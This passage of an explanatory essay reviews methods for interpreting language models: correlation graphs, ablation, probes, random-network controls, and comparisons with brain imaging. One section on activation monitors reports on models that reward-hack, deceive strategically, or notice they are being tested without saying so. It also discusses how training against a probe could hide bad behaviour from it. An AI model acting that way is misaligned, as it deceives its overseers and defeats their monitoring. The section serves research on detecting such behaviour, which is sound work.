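If Σ is the table of covariances between units, the rotation turns it into

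$$\Sigma' = Q\,\Sigma\,Q^{T}$$

If two units each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, rotating them by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to their sum and another proportional to their difference. These coordinates have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and their correlation is zero. The rotation removes the edge from the correlation graph, although the model computes exactly what it did before.

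The same is possible for a whole layer. For any collection of texts, there is a rotation, known as principal component analysis, that makes every correlation zero across the pooled tokens. The graph then has no edges at all. (Graphs of single texts would still have some, because their correlations differ from the pooled ones.)

A random rotation has a very different effect. If a single unit of Qwen2.5-7B reaches 13,248 at the first token, rotation spreads this value over all 3,584 units, and each typically jumps by about 221. Nearly every pair of units would then have a correlation close to 1 or −1, and no unit would be a hub. The same model can therefore have a graph with a few hubs, a graph in which almost every pair of units is connected, or an empty graph.

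This is a problem for claims about particular units, but not for the prediction of perplexity. A linear probe that works on the covariances in one set of coordinates has an exact counterpart in any other, with its weights rotated to match. The covariances as a whole could therefore contain information about performance even if no single edge or hub meant anything.

Massive activations keep turning up in one or two units, which would not happen if training treated all directions alike. This suggests that a model's original coordinates aren't entirely arbitrary. It is a reason to study those units, but it doesn't justify treating every coordinate as a natural part of the model.

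A researcher could test which findings depend on the choice of coordinates by rotating the model at random and repeating the whole analysis. Alternatively, they could build the graph from the units inside the feed-forward part of each layer, where the network applies a non-linear function to each unit separately. Rotating the residual stream leaves these units unchanged, so the graph would not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

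### What disabling the hubs shows

Besides recording correlations, Zheng and colleagues disabled units in five Qwen2.5 models. They set 1 percent of the units in each model's middle layer to zero at every token and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Accuracy fell by less than 1 percent when they chose the units at random and by at least 20 percent when they chose the most active ones. When they chose the hubs, it fell by 45.4 percent in the smallest model and 69.8 percent in the largest.

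These figures appear to mean that every model was reduced to guessing. In another experiment, the 1.5B model scored just over 51 percent after a loss of 11.73 percent, so it must have started at about 58 to 63 percent. Disabling its hubs lowered its score by 57.5 percent. If that is a share of the original score, the model ended at about 25 to 27 percent, and guessing yields 25 percent on a test with four options. Larger models may have dropped further only because they started with higher scores.

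This experiment is causal evidence that the hubs matter. Zheng and colleagues also see it as causal evidence that models use their topological structure, but it changed units rather than edges, and researchers had already found that disabling a few extreme units can severely degrade a model's performance. *BERT Busters* (2021) showed this in six BERT-family models by changing less than 0.0001 percent of their weights, without using a correlation graph. The paper found similar units in GPT-2 and three other models, though the effect of disabling them varied.

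Sun, Chen and colleagues show how misleading setting such units to zero can be. They changed only the massive activations, in the layer where these first appear, and measured average accuracy on five sets of questions.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |

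Setting the activations to zero made the model fail, but fixing them at their average made almost no difference. The model depends on these large values, but they carry hardly any information about the text. If Zheng and colleagues' hubs are similar, disabling them would break the model without revealing anything about how the units work together.

The natural control is to set the hubs to their averages instead of zero. Researchers should use one average for the first token and another for the rest, because a single average over all tokens would erase the special value at the first one. If accuracy still collapsed, the hubs would have to carry information that varies from token to token.

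Hubs also outperformed the most active units in this experiment, which is some evidence that degree adds information. Zheng and colleagues found some further evidence when they disabled the 10 percent of units with the lowest degree and the 1.5B model lost only 2.86 percent of its accuracy. But language models often tolerate the loss of randomly chosen units, so this second result needs a comparison with random pruning.

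He et al. tried to test an edge directly by taking a strongly correlated pair of units and replacing one unit's activations with its partner's, with its partner's negated, or with random values. Copying the partner's activations did little harm, random values did more, and negated values did the most. They infer that the relationship between the units matters.

The same order would be likely even if it didn't. For two units with variance 1 and correlation *r*, the average squared change from replacing one unit's values is 2(1 − *r*) with a copy of the other's, 2 with unrelated random values and 2(1 + *r*) with a reversed copy. If *r* is 0.9, the changes are 0.2, 2 and 3.8. The reversed copy may have done the most damage because it was the biggest change.

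A better test would vary only the relationship between the two units and keep the size of the change the same. For example, a researcher could replace both units' activations with those recorded on another text, then repeat the test taking each unit's activations from a separate text. The new values would be equally foreign in both cases, but only the first would preserve the correlation between the units. If the model did better in the first case, that would be evidence that it uses the relationship.

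### Functional networks from an fMRI method

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) borrowed a different tool from brain imaging for *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*. Independent component analysis (ICA) treats the recorded signals as mixtures of a smaller number of hidden sources:

$$X = AS$$

Here *X* contains the activity of the units, *S* contains the sources, and *A* shows how strongly each source contributes to each unit. ICA estimates sources that are as statistically independent as possible. The units with the largest entries in *A* for one source form a functional network.

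They applied ICA to the outputs of the feed-forward part of every layer, which gives 9,216 units for GPT-2. They extracted ten template networks from one set of texts. They then analysed further texts one by one and counted a network as a match if its overlap with a template was more than 0.2. Overlap is the number of units in both networks divided by the number in at least one. Two networks of 30 units each have an overlap of 0.2 if they share ten units.

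Liu and colleagues' tables add up to about 2,700 matches for GPT-2, 650 for Qwen2.5-3B and only 19 for the larger ChatGLM3-6B. The team suggests that bigger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few to find the same networks again. That may be right, but a simpler interpretation is that the method did not find stable networks in ChatGLM3.

The matches in the other two models are far more frequent than they would be for randomly chosen sets of units. But massive activations could produce some of them. ICA searches for sources whose values are as far from normally distributed as possible, and a signal that is flat except for one huge jump is very far from normal. The network for such a source would consist of the units that jump together, and it would recur from text to text. In Qwen2.5-3B, most templates had few or no matches, while one had between 55 and 73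 in each of the four kinds of text (news, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code). Repeating the analysis without the first token would show whether that network is more than a set of units that jump together.

When Liu and colleagues masked all ten networks in GPT-2, which together make up less than 2 percent of its units, accuracy at sorting news articles fell from 86 to 56 percent. Masking a random 15 percent of units lowered accuracy by only about one point. A few networks accounted for much of the damage. Masking just one network of 36 units reduced accuracy to 57 percent, while masking another of 72 units had little effect.

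In Qwen2.5-3B, the same treatment reduced accuracy to zero on several tasks, including one with only two possible answers, where guessing would score about 50 percent. The model must therefore have stopped giving usable answers, and Liu and colleagues report that it could no longer generate coherent text. A model in that state will fail every test, so this experiment can't show that a network performs a particular function.

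They also tried the reverse, keeping only the units in the extracted networks. Performance returned to normal as they added more networks, and they estimate that about 10 percent of all units are enough. For GPT-2, the figure varied a lot between tasks, from roughly 8 percent for recognising paraphrases to 34 percent for deciding whether a sentence answers a question. To show that the networks matter as groups, they would need to compare the networks with equally large sets of units chosen only for high variance.

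One advantage of ICA over a correlation graph is that it should recover the same sources after the residual stream is rotated, since it is designed to separate sources however they are mixed. The rotation would still change which units belong to each network and the effect of masking them.

Some uses don't require the networks to have any particular meaning. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025) uses them to decide which units to keep in a smaller model, and *FNF* (2026) uses them to decide whether two models belong to the same family. Networks used to identify a model's family only have to be stable and distinctive, so even artefacts could work.

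### Graphs of features

The nodes of a graph can also be features from a sparse autoencoder, with an edge between features that tend to be active on the same tokens. This avoids most of the rotation problem, because a feature's direction rotates along with the activations. An edge between "French" and "legal language" is also easier to interpret than one between units 62 and 318.

But the autoencoder now determines the nodes. A larger one may split a feature into several narrower ones, which changes the number of nodes and their degrees. A finding about such a graph is therefore more convincing if it holds for autoencoders of several sizes.

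Common causes also remain a problem. Suppose that 10 percent of the tokens come from French texts, and that two features are active only in those texts, each at a tenth of the tokens and independently of the other. Each is then active at 1 percent of all tokens, so by chance they should coincide at one token in 10,000. They actually coincide at one in 1,000, ten times as often, because both are active only in French. Computing the graph separately for each language or topic would remove the edge between them, provided that the researcher thought of the right categories.

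The choice of measure also matters because features differ widely in how often they are active. Suppose one feature is active at 1 percent of tokens, and another is active at all of those tokens and at 10 percent overall. Their Pearson correlation is only 0.30, even though their overlap is as large as their frequencies allow. A cutoff that suits features of similar frequency would miss this edge, while a graph based on raw counts would turn the most frequently active features into hubs. A null model can correct for frequency by shuffling the tokens at which each feature is active within each text. This preserves how often the feature occurs in the text but removes any tendency to coincide with other features at particular tokens.

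## What a successful probe or biomarker shows

Many researchers record a network's activity to decode it, which means predicting something from it, and they don't need to know how the network is connected. A probe might predict whether a film review is favourable. A biomarker is a measurement that predicts something about a patient, such as whether a drug will help. Anyone can check a prediction against what happens, so decoding avoids many of the problems with hidden causes and causal direction. Problems arise when someone treats a successful prediction as evidence that the network has learned a property or uses it.

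### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009 the psychologist Craig Bennett and three colleagues presented an fMRI study of a dead salmon. They showed the fish photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. For each voxel, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, and counted the voxel as active if a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. A small cluster of voxels inside the fish's brain cavity met this threshold.

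The salmon's brain appeared active because of the number of tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, and Bennett, Baird and colleagues point out in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that with so many tests, at least one false positive is almost certain. At a threshold of one in a thousand, we should expect about 130. Researchers can correct for this by making the threshold stricter, most simply by dividing it by the number of tests, which turns 0.05 into about 0.0000004. After correction, the salmon's brain showed no activity.

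In an account that Stanford Law School reproduces, Bennett says that some false positives were to be expected, but he was amazed that three active voxels sat together along the midline of the salmon's brain. A false positive can easily appear in a place that seems to make sense. Correlation graphs involve even more tests than scans do. At the salmon study's threshold, the 13 million pairs of units in a large layer would give about 13,000 edges by chance.

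*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated the main patterns in every layer with whether the review was positive. Some correlations were nominally significant. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

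The correlations involve the same mistake as the salmon study. About one pattern in 20 will pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, and the researchers left out the correction on purpose. The probe succeeds for a different reason, because an untrained network does process sentences, whereas a dead fish's brain does not process photographs. Random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it, so the average activation still depends on which words the sentence contains, and a probe can learn that "awful" tends to mean a bad review. That information is present in the activations, and no correction for multiple tests will remove it, but it does not show that the network computed the sentiment.

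### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance or on arbitrary choices | The salmon's active voxels |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A straight line fitted to a U-shaped relation |
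| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Different networks with the same covariances |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | Decodable sentiment presented as proof that the network computes sentiment |

The untrained BERT example involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and a comparison with untrained networks can expose much of the mismatch.

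The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four because better estimates don't resolve it. It affects causal explanations too, but for probes it means that many rules can fit the same training examples. A rule based on the word "awful" and one based on the overall opinion might score equally well on ordinary film reviews, but they would classify a review that praises an "awful" villain differently.

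### Testing against randomised networks

The paper proposes a test of whether a method finds more in a trained network than in random ones. The researcher chooses a measure of success, *T*, such as a probe's accuracy on sentences it has not seen, and calculates it for the trained network. The next step is to make *B* copies of the network with random weights, train a new probe on each in the same way and calculate *T* again. The p-value is

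$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Both numbers in the fraction include the trained network, because it would be another random draw if training had made no difference. Twenty random networks are enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because the lowest possible *p* is then 1/21.

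The researchers tried the test on three properties, with 100 random networks each time.

| Property | Model | Better than guessing? | Better than the random networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Yes, in every layer | In no layer |
| Part of speech | BERT | Yes | In the middle layers only |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Yes | In the final layers |

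For the places, they randomised only the layers and kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. Much of the model's apparent map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings. The same comparison would be useful for the probes that Zheng and colleagues trained to predict locations from correlation graphs.

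A layer that fails the test can still contain the information, because the test measures what the trained layers add. Parts of speech can largely be decoded from the tokens themselves, so a probe can recover much of that information even from a random network.

The sentiment result should be interpreted more cautiously. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, and an advantage that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Random networks can also easily do well on this task, because individual words reveal so much about a review's sentiment. The researchers suggest trying a property that a probe can't detect from the tokens alone. One could use phrases such as "not bad at all", where counting positive and negative words gives the wrong answer.

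Different null models also test different things. Randomising every weight shows what training contributed, while randomising everything except the embeddings shows what training contributed in the later layers. The paper also suggests randomly rotating the residual stream, which takes almost no computation. That would be a good null model for a claim about particular units, but useless for testing the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, because rotation doesn't affect it.

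### Control tasks

Researchers who train probes had noticed the problem years earlier. A powerful enough probe may learn the task by itself, using the activations only to identify the words. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For example, "cat" might always have tag 7 and "run" tag 31. They then trained a probe to predict the tags. No network could have learned the tags in advance, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

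A linear probe and a small neural network both reached about 97 percent accuracy at identifying parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, a language model that slightly predates BERT. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71 percent and the neural network about 93 percent. The neural network's success on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's, since the network could do nearly as well with tags that meant nothing.

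Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but clearly less selective.

A control task scrambles the labels, while the test against random networks scrambles the network instead. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. A selective probe is doing more than memorising a list of words, but random layers might also have preserved the information it reads.

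### Interpretable features from random transformers

Sparse autoencoders seem less open to this objection because they are trained without labels, and many of the features they find still make sense to people. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding such features is evidence of something the model has learned.

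Heap et al. (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from texts in which it was active. A language model then used the description to judge whether the feature was really active on marked tokens in a text. The feature counted as interpretable if these judgments were usually correct.

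In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random embedding, and the scores fell nearly to chance. A random network is therefore enough to produce features that score well, as long as each token keeps the same embedding.

In the random networks, a typical feature was active on only one or a few tokens, which makes it very easy to describe and so helps its score. In the trained networks, features were active on an increasingly wide range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The average score did not reflect this difference, but a simple measure of how many tokens each feature responds to did.

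Other results also limit the criticism. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and Heap and colleagues likewise saw a larger gap in their smaller models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that language may be a special case, because many of its concepts are rare and tied to particular words, so a random network passes on structure in its input that already makes sense to us. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

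Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the autoencoder rather than the model. In one version they fixed the direction of every feature at random, and in another they did the same with the weights that determine when each feature is active. They trained the rest as usual on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72 for normal ones.

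One of their baselines is less random than it sounds, because it lets each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The feature can therefore still learn a lot. The baselines with completely fixed parts are a cleaner comparison, although their trained parts can partly make up for the fixed ones.

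Their experiment with synthetic data is harder to dismiss because the true features are known. They built activations from 3,200 features, some far more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth kind recovered 43 percent of the features. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the features that generated the data.

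### Information that a network doesn't use

If a probe does far better on a trained network than on any random one, training must have shaped the information the probe decodes, but the network may still not use it. For example, if a layer holds two numbers, *a* and *b*, and later layers use only *a*, a probe can decode *b* perfectly even though changing *b* would not affect the output.

Yanai Elazar and colleagues designed a test for this in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They remove a property from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes. If *w* is the list of a linear probe's weights and *h* the list of activations, then

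$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

is the list of activations with the probe's direction removed. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so they train one, remove its direction as well and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.

They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Accuracy started at about 94 percent because the input included the word.

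| Property removed | Directions removed (out of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |

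A probe could detect both properties in the last two rows, but removing information about broad parts of speech badly hurt BERT's performance, while removing information about the starts of phrases did not hurt it at all. Across all the properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the model's performance depended on the information.

The first row shows why the random comparison matters. BERT's accuracy fell to 7 percent, but removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage because little of the layer remained. We can therefore learn hardly anything about grammatical relations in particular from that drop.

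Amnesic probing can also lead researchers to the wrong property. Suppose that *a* and *b* correlate at 0.8, but later layers use only *a*. The first probe for *b* finds *b* itself, which the researcher removes. A second probe can still predict *b* from *a*, so the researcher removes *a* too, and the model's output gets much worse. It would look as if the model needed *b*, when it used only *a*. Removing random directions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because few random directions carry much information about *a*.

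Elazar and colleagues used a second control to check whether the removal had destroyed other information. They gave the model the true labels back and trained it further. If the labels alone restore its accuracy, the removal probably didn't destroy much else. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered completely, but the extra training might also have repaired other damage.

A null result is also ambiguous, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and the model might use the same information in a non-linear form. So the result for phrases shows that, at least for this task, BERT's last layer doesn't need a linear signal for where phrases start, though earlier layers might.

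### Prediction from brain scans

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a network uses the information. A barometer can forecast a storm without causing it. Similarly, if doctors could use a brain scan to predict which patients would respond to a drug, the scan would be valuable even if nobody knew why it worked, as long as it worked on new patients.

Brain scans have mostly failed to meet this standard. Brain-wide association studies look for correlations between features of the brain, such as the edges of a correlation graph, and traits such as test scores or psychiatric symptoms. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022), Scott Marek and colleagues analysed data from about 50,000 people and found much weaker associations than most researchers had assumed. Only the strongest 1 percent had correlations above 0.06 in magnitude. Replication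 began to improve when samples reached the thousands, but a typical brain imaging study had about 25 participants.

For one edge chosen in advance, a researcher needs about 2,200 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 at the usual significance threshold. A graph of 400 regions has 79,800 edges. If the researcher tests all of them and applies the simplest correction for that many tests, the same chance of detecting that correlation requires about 9,400 people.

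With 25 people, a correlation has to exceed 0.40 to be significant. If the true value is 0.06, every significant result is at least six times too large or has the wrong sign. Journals that prefer significant results will then publish exaggerated ones, even if every researcher is careful.

Leon Ooi and colleagues gave a more hopeful answer in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (*Nature*, 2025). They predicted 76 traits in nine datasets while varying the number of people and the length of the scans. For scans of up to about 20 minutes, accuracy depended on the total scanning time across all participants, so doubling scan length helped about as much as doubling the number of people. Beyond that, adding people helped more than lengthening scans. But recruiting people is expensive, and 30-minute scans were the most economical on average, costing 22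 percent less than 10-minute scans for the same accuracy.

Longer scans help because noise in the measurement weakens every correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation between people that isn't noise. If it is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.10 appears as 0.07. Doubling the scan length raises reliability to about 0.67 under the standard formula, which raises the observed correlation to 0.08. The number of people needed to detect it falls by a quarter, from about 1,570 to 1,180.

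McIntosh (2026), in *Commentary on Ooi et al. 2025*, welcomes this result but warns that a reliable measure need not correspond to a stable mechanism. Two people can have equally reliable correlation graphs while their brains move between quite different states. He expects prediction to succeed when the brain's state during the scan is relevant to the behaviour, but thinks it may fail otherwise, however long the scan. He also notes that models combining many edges did better than single edges in both Marek's and Ooi's work.

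Longer scans also measure some artefacts more reliably, including those caused by head motion, which is partly a stable trait. A model could predict restlessness, or anything related to it, from the effect of motion on the correlations. It might pass every test on new patients from the same hospital but fail at a hospital that corrects for motion more thoroughly. Even where the model worked, a camera would be a cheaper way to measure head motion.

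### Monitors that read activations

AI companies similarly want to predict when a model is about to do something harmful, and they can read its activations while it works. Until recently they relied mainly on its outputs and written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team considers relying on these increasingly risky because more of a model's reasoning now takes place without appearing in the text (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

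For years the team's main aim was to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. It now prioritises research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect activations. Some of these monitors already run in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar turn away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

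Several kinds of decoder can serve as monitors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating and that its probes can detect the cheating in real time. A probe can't show by itself whether models "know" that they are cheating, but it can work as a monitor either way.

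Even single units can be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected units inside the feed-forward layers of open models and used them to detect harmful text without any training. The units generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstructions rather than true descriptions, so a description can be plausible and wrong. Fraser-Taliente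 and colleagues therefore checked these findings with independent methods. Running the procedure on a model with random weights would be another useful check, for the same reason as with sparse autoencoders.

### When the inputs change

A monitor has to work on inputs that its designers did not foresee. Suppose that 90 percent of the harmful requests in the training data and 10 percent of the harmless ones contain computer code. A probe that has learned only to recognise code will catch 90 percent of the harmful requests and raise false alarms on 10 percent of the harmless ones. It will do equally well on new requests with the same proportions of code. If a company then adds the probe to a programming assistant, where 80 percent of harmless requests contain code, the false alarm rate will rise to 80 percent. The probe will also miss any harmful request that contains no code.

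Code is a confounder in the training data here. To avoid the problem, the probe's designers would need training examples in which code and harm vary independently, but not a causal account of harm. They should also test the probe on whole categories of input left out of training, because a random sample of held-out examples will share the confounder.

Some evidence suggests that probes can work on cases unlike those they were trained on. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained linear probes on simple cases of honesty and deception, then tested them on quite different ones, such as a model concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies. The paper still describes this performance as inadequate for a robust defence. If one reply in 10,000 is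 deceptive, a false alarm rate of 1 percent means that only about one alert in a hundred is genuine. Such a probe could select replies for a slower and more expensive check, but its alerts would be too unreliable to act on directly.

A less obvious change is in the length of the input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing kinds of probe did badly when they moved from short inputs to long ones. For example, if a probe averages its score over all tokens, ten suspicious tokens raise the average noticeably in a text of 50 tokens but barely in one of 50,000. Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution but gives a long text many more chances to cause a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues changed how their probes combine tokens and trained them on more varied inputs, and both steps were necessary for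 the probes to work broadly. Google has since used such probes to detect misuse of Gemini.

These tests cover particular changes, and the next change may be of a different kind. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. An update to the monitored model may also alter how it represents a property, so developers have to retest a probe on each new version. If they also train the model to avoid setting off the probe, it may behave better, or it may behave just as badly but with activations the probe doesn't detect. Neuroscientists don't have this last problem, since nobody trains a patient's brain to lower the reading on a scan.

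## What interventions on artificial networks settle

A probe can show that a model contains some information, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. Anyone with a model's weights can intervene on any unit at any token of any text.

### Ablation and patching on one sentence

Suppose a language model has read "The keys to the cabinet" and must predict the next word. The right verb is "are", because the subject is "keys", although the nearest noun is singular. A convenient measure of the model's preference is

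$$D = \ln p(\text{are}) - \ln p(\text{is})$$

If *D* is 3, the model assigns "are" about 20 times the probability of "is". The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedures are standard.

Ablation takes two runs. In the first, the model processes the sentence normally and the researcher records *D*. In the second, the researcher sets one unit to zero, or to its average over many texts, lets the later layers compute with the new value, and records *D* again. If *D* falls from 3 to 1, removing the unit reduces the model's preference for "are" in this sentence by two-thirds.

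Activation patching takes three runs and a second sentence, "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is".

1. The researcher runs the model on the plural sentence, records the activations and notes *D*, which is 3.
2. The researcher runs it on the singular sentence and notes *D*, which is −3.
3. The researcher runs the singular sentence again, but replaces one unit's activation at the word "key" with the value recorded at "keys". The later layers compute as usual, and *D* is now −1.5.

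Researchers often report the result as a share of the gap between the two sentences:

$$\frac{-1.5-(-3)}{3-(-3)} = 0.25$$

Changing this one activation therefore has a quarter of the effect of changing the word itself.

Ablation and patching can give different answers about the same unit. If a unit has the same value on two inputs, patching that value from one to the other changes nothing, yet setting it to zero might ruin the prediction. Ablation measures how much the model depends on a unit, while patching measures how much of the difference between two inputs passes through it.

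Testing every unit this way is slow. LLaMA-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 4,096 units, so patching each unit at each of five tokens would take 655,360 runs for one pair of sentences. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) notes that automated searches for circuits, the parts of a model that perform a particular task, rely on patching or approximations of it. These searches are often slow, and the approximations introduce errors.

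### Recovering a hidden inhibition

Interventions can reveal an influence that correlation hides. In the earlier example of a common cause, *z* drives both *x* and *y*, and *x* inhibits *y* with a strength of −0.5:

$$x = 2z + e_1, \qquad y = 2z - 0.5x + e_2$$

The correlation between *x* and *y* is 0.45, and the straight line that best predicts *y* from *x* has a slope of +0.3. A researcher who only observed the two variables would conclude that raising *x* raises *y*.

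Now suppose the researcher sets *x* directly. This overrides the first equation but not the second, so *z* still affects *y* but no longer determines *x*. The average of *y* is 0 when the researcher sets *x* to 0 and −0.5 when they set it to 1, so the slope is −0.5, the true strength of the connection.

Intervening on *x* also works without the random disturbances *e*₁ and *e*₂, which a language model lacks once its input is fixed. If *z* is 1, then *x* is 2 and *y* is 1. Running the same input again with *x* set to 3 gives *y* = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so raising *x* by one lowers *y* by 0.5. Because there is no noise, two runs are enough to find the connection exactly, although the same lack of noise made it impossible to infer from observation.

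Real networks are nonlinear, so the effect of a change depends on its size and on the input. Running a network on the same input with and without the change gives the exact effect for that input, but a general claim requires an average over many inputs.

### Problems that full access removes

Several of the main difficulties of brain research disappear when a researcher has the weights.

| Problem in brain research | Why it disappears |
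|---|---|
| Measurement noise | The researcher reads the same numbers that the next layer uses |
| Hidden units | The computer can save every activation |
| Unknown direction | The layers run in a known order, and a change to one affects only later steps |
| Scarce data | The model can process as many texts as the researcher can afford to run |
| Unrepeatable trials | The same input gives the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences |

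The difference in the last row matters most in practice. Chettih and Harvey would have needed thousands of repeats to measure a single pair of mouse neurons well, and a damaged brain can reorganise. A model's weights do not change after an ablation, and the researcher can undo it at once.

### Whether selective units matter more

Since researchers can measure both correlations and causal effects in the same network, they can check whether one predicts the other. An early test concerned selectivity. Neuroscientists have long taken an interest in neurons that respond mainly to one kind of stimulus, and AI researchers had found similar units in artificial networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether such units were especially important in networks that classify images. They measured a unit's selectivity as

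$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8.

They then set each unit to zero and measured how much worse the network became. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on small photographs, each "unit" was a group that applies the same filter across the image. The correlation there was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Selective units were also no more important in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs.

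Depth probably explains part of the negative correlation. In the networks trained on small photographs, selectivity rose from early to late layers, while ablation did more damage in early layers. Pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. Morcos and colleagues also analysed each layer separately and still found a negative relationship in the early layers and none in the later ones, so high selectivity did not identify the units whose ablation did the most damage.

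According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), a second group later confirmed this result for single units, but when they ablated many units together, they found signs that selectivity was mildly beneficial. Several units may do the same job, in which case losing one does little harm.

Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed selective units to learn. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by penalizing selectivity during training. The networks did not need to learn selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them worse. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selectivity matters early in training. A unit's importance to the finished network can therefore differ from its importance to learning.

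### Units found with a brain localiser

Correlational methods have been more successful at finding important units in language models. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a procedure that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, and compared how strongly each unit responded to the two. They defined the model's language network as the 1 percent of units that responded most selectively to sentences.

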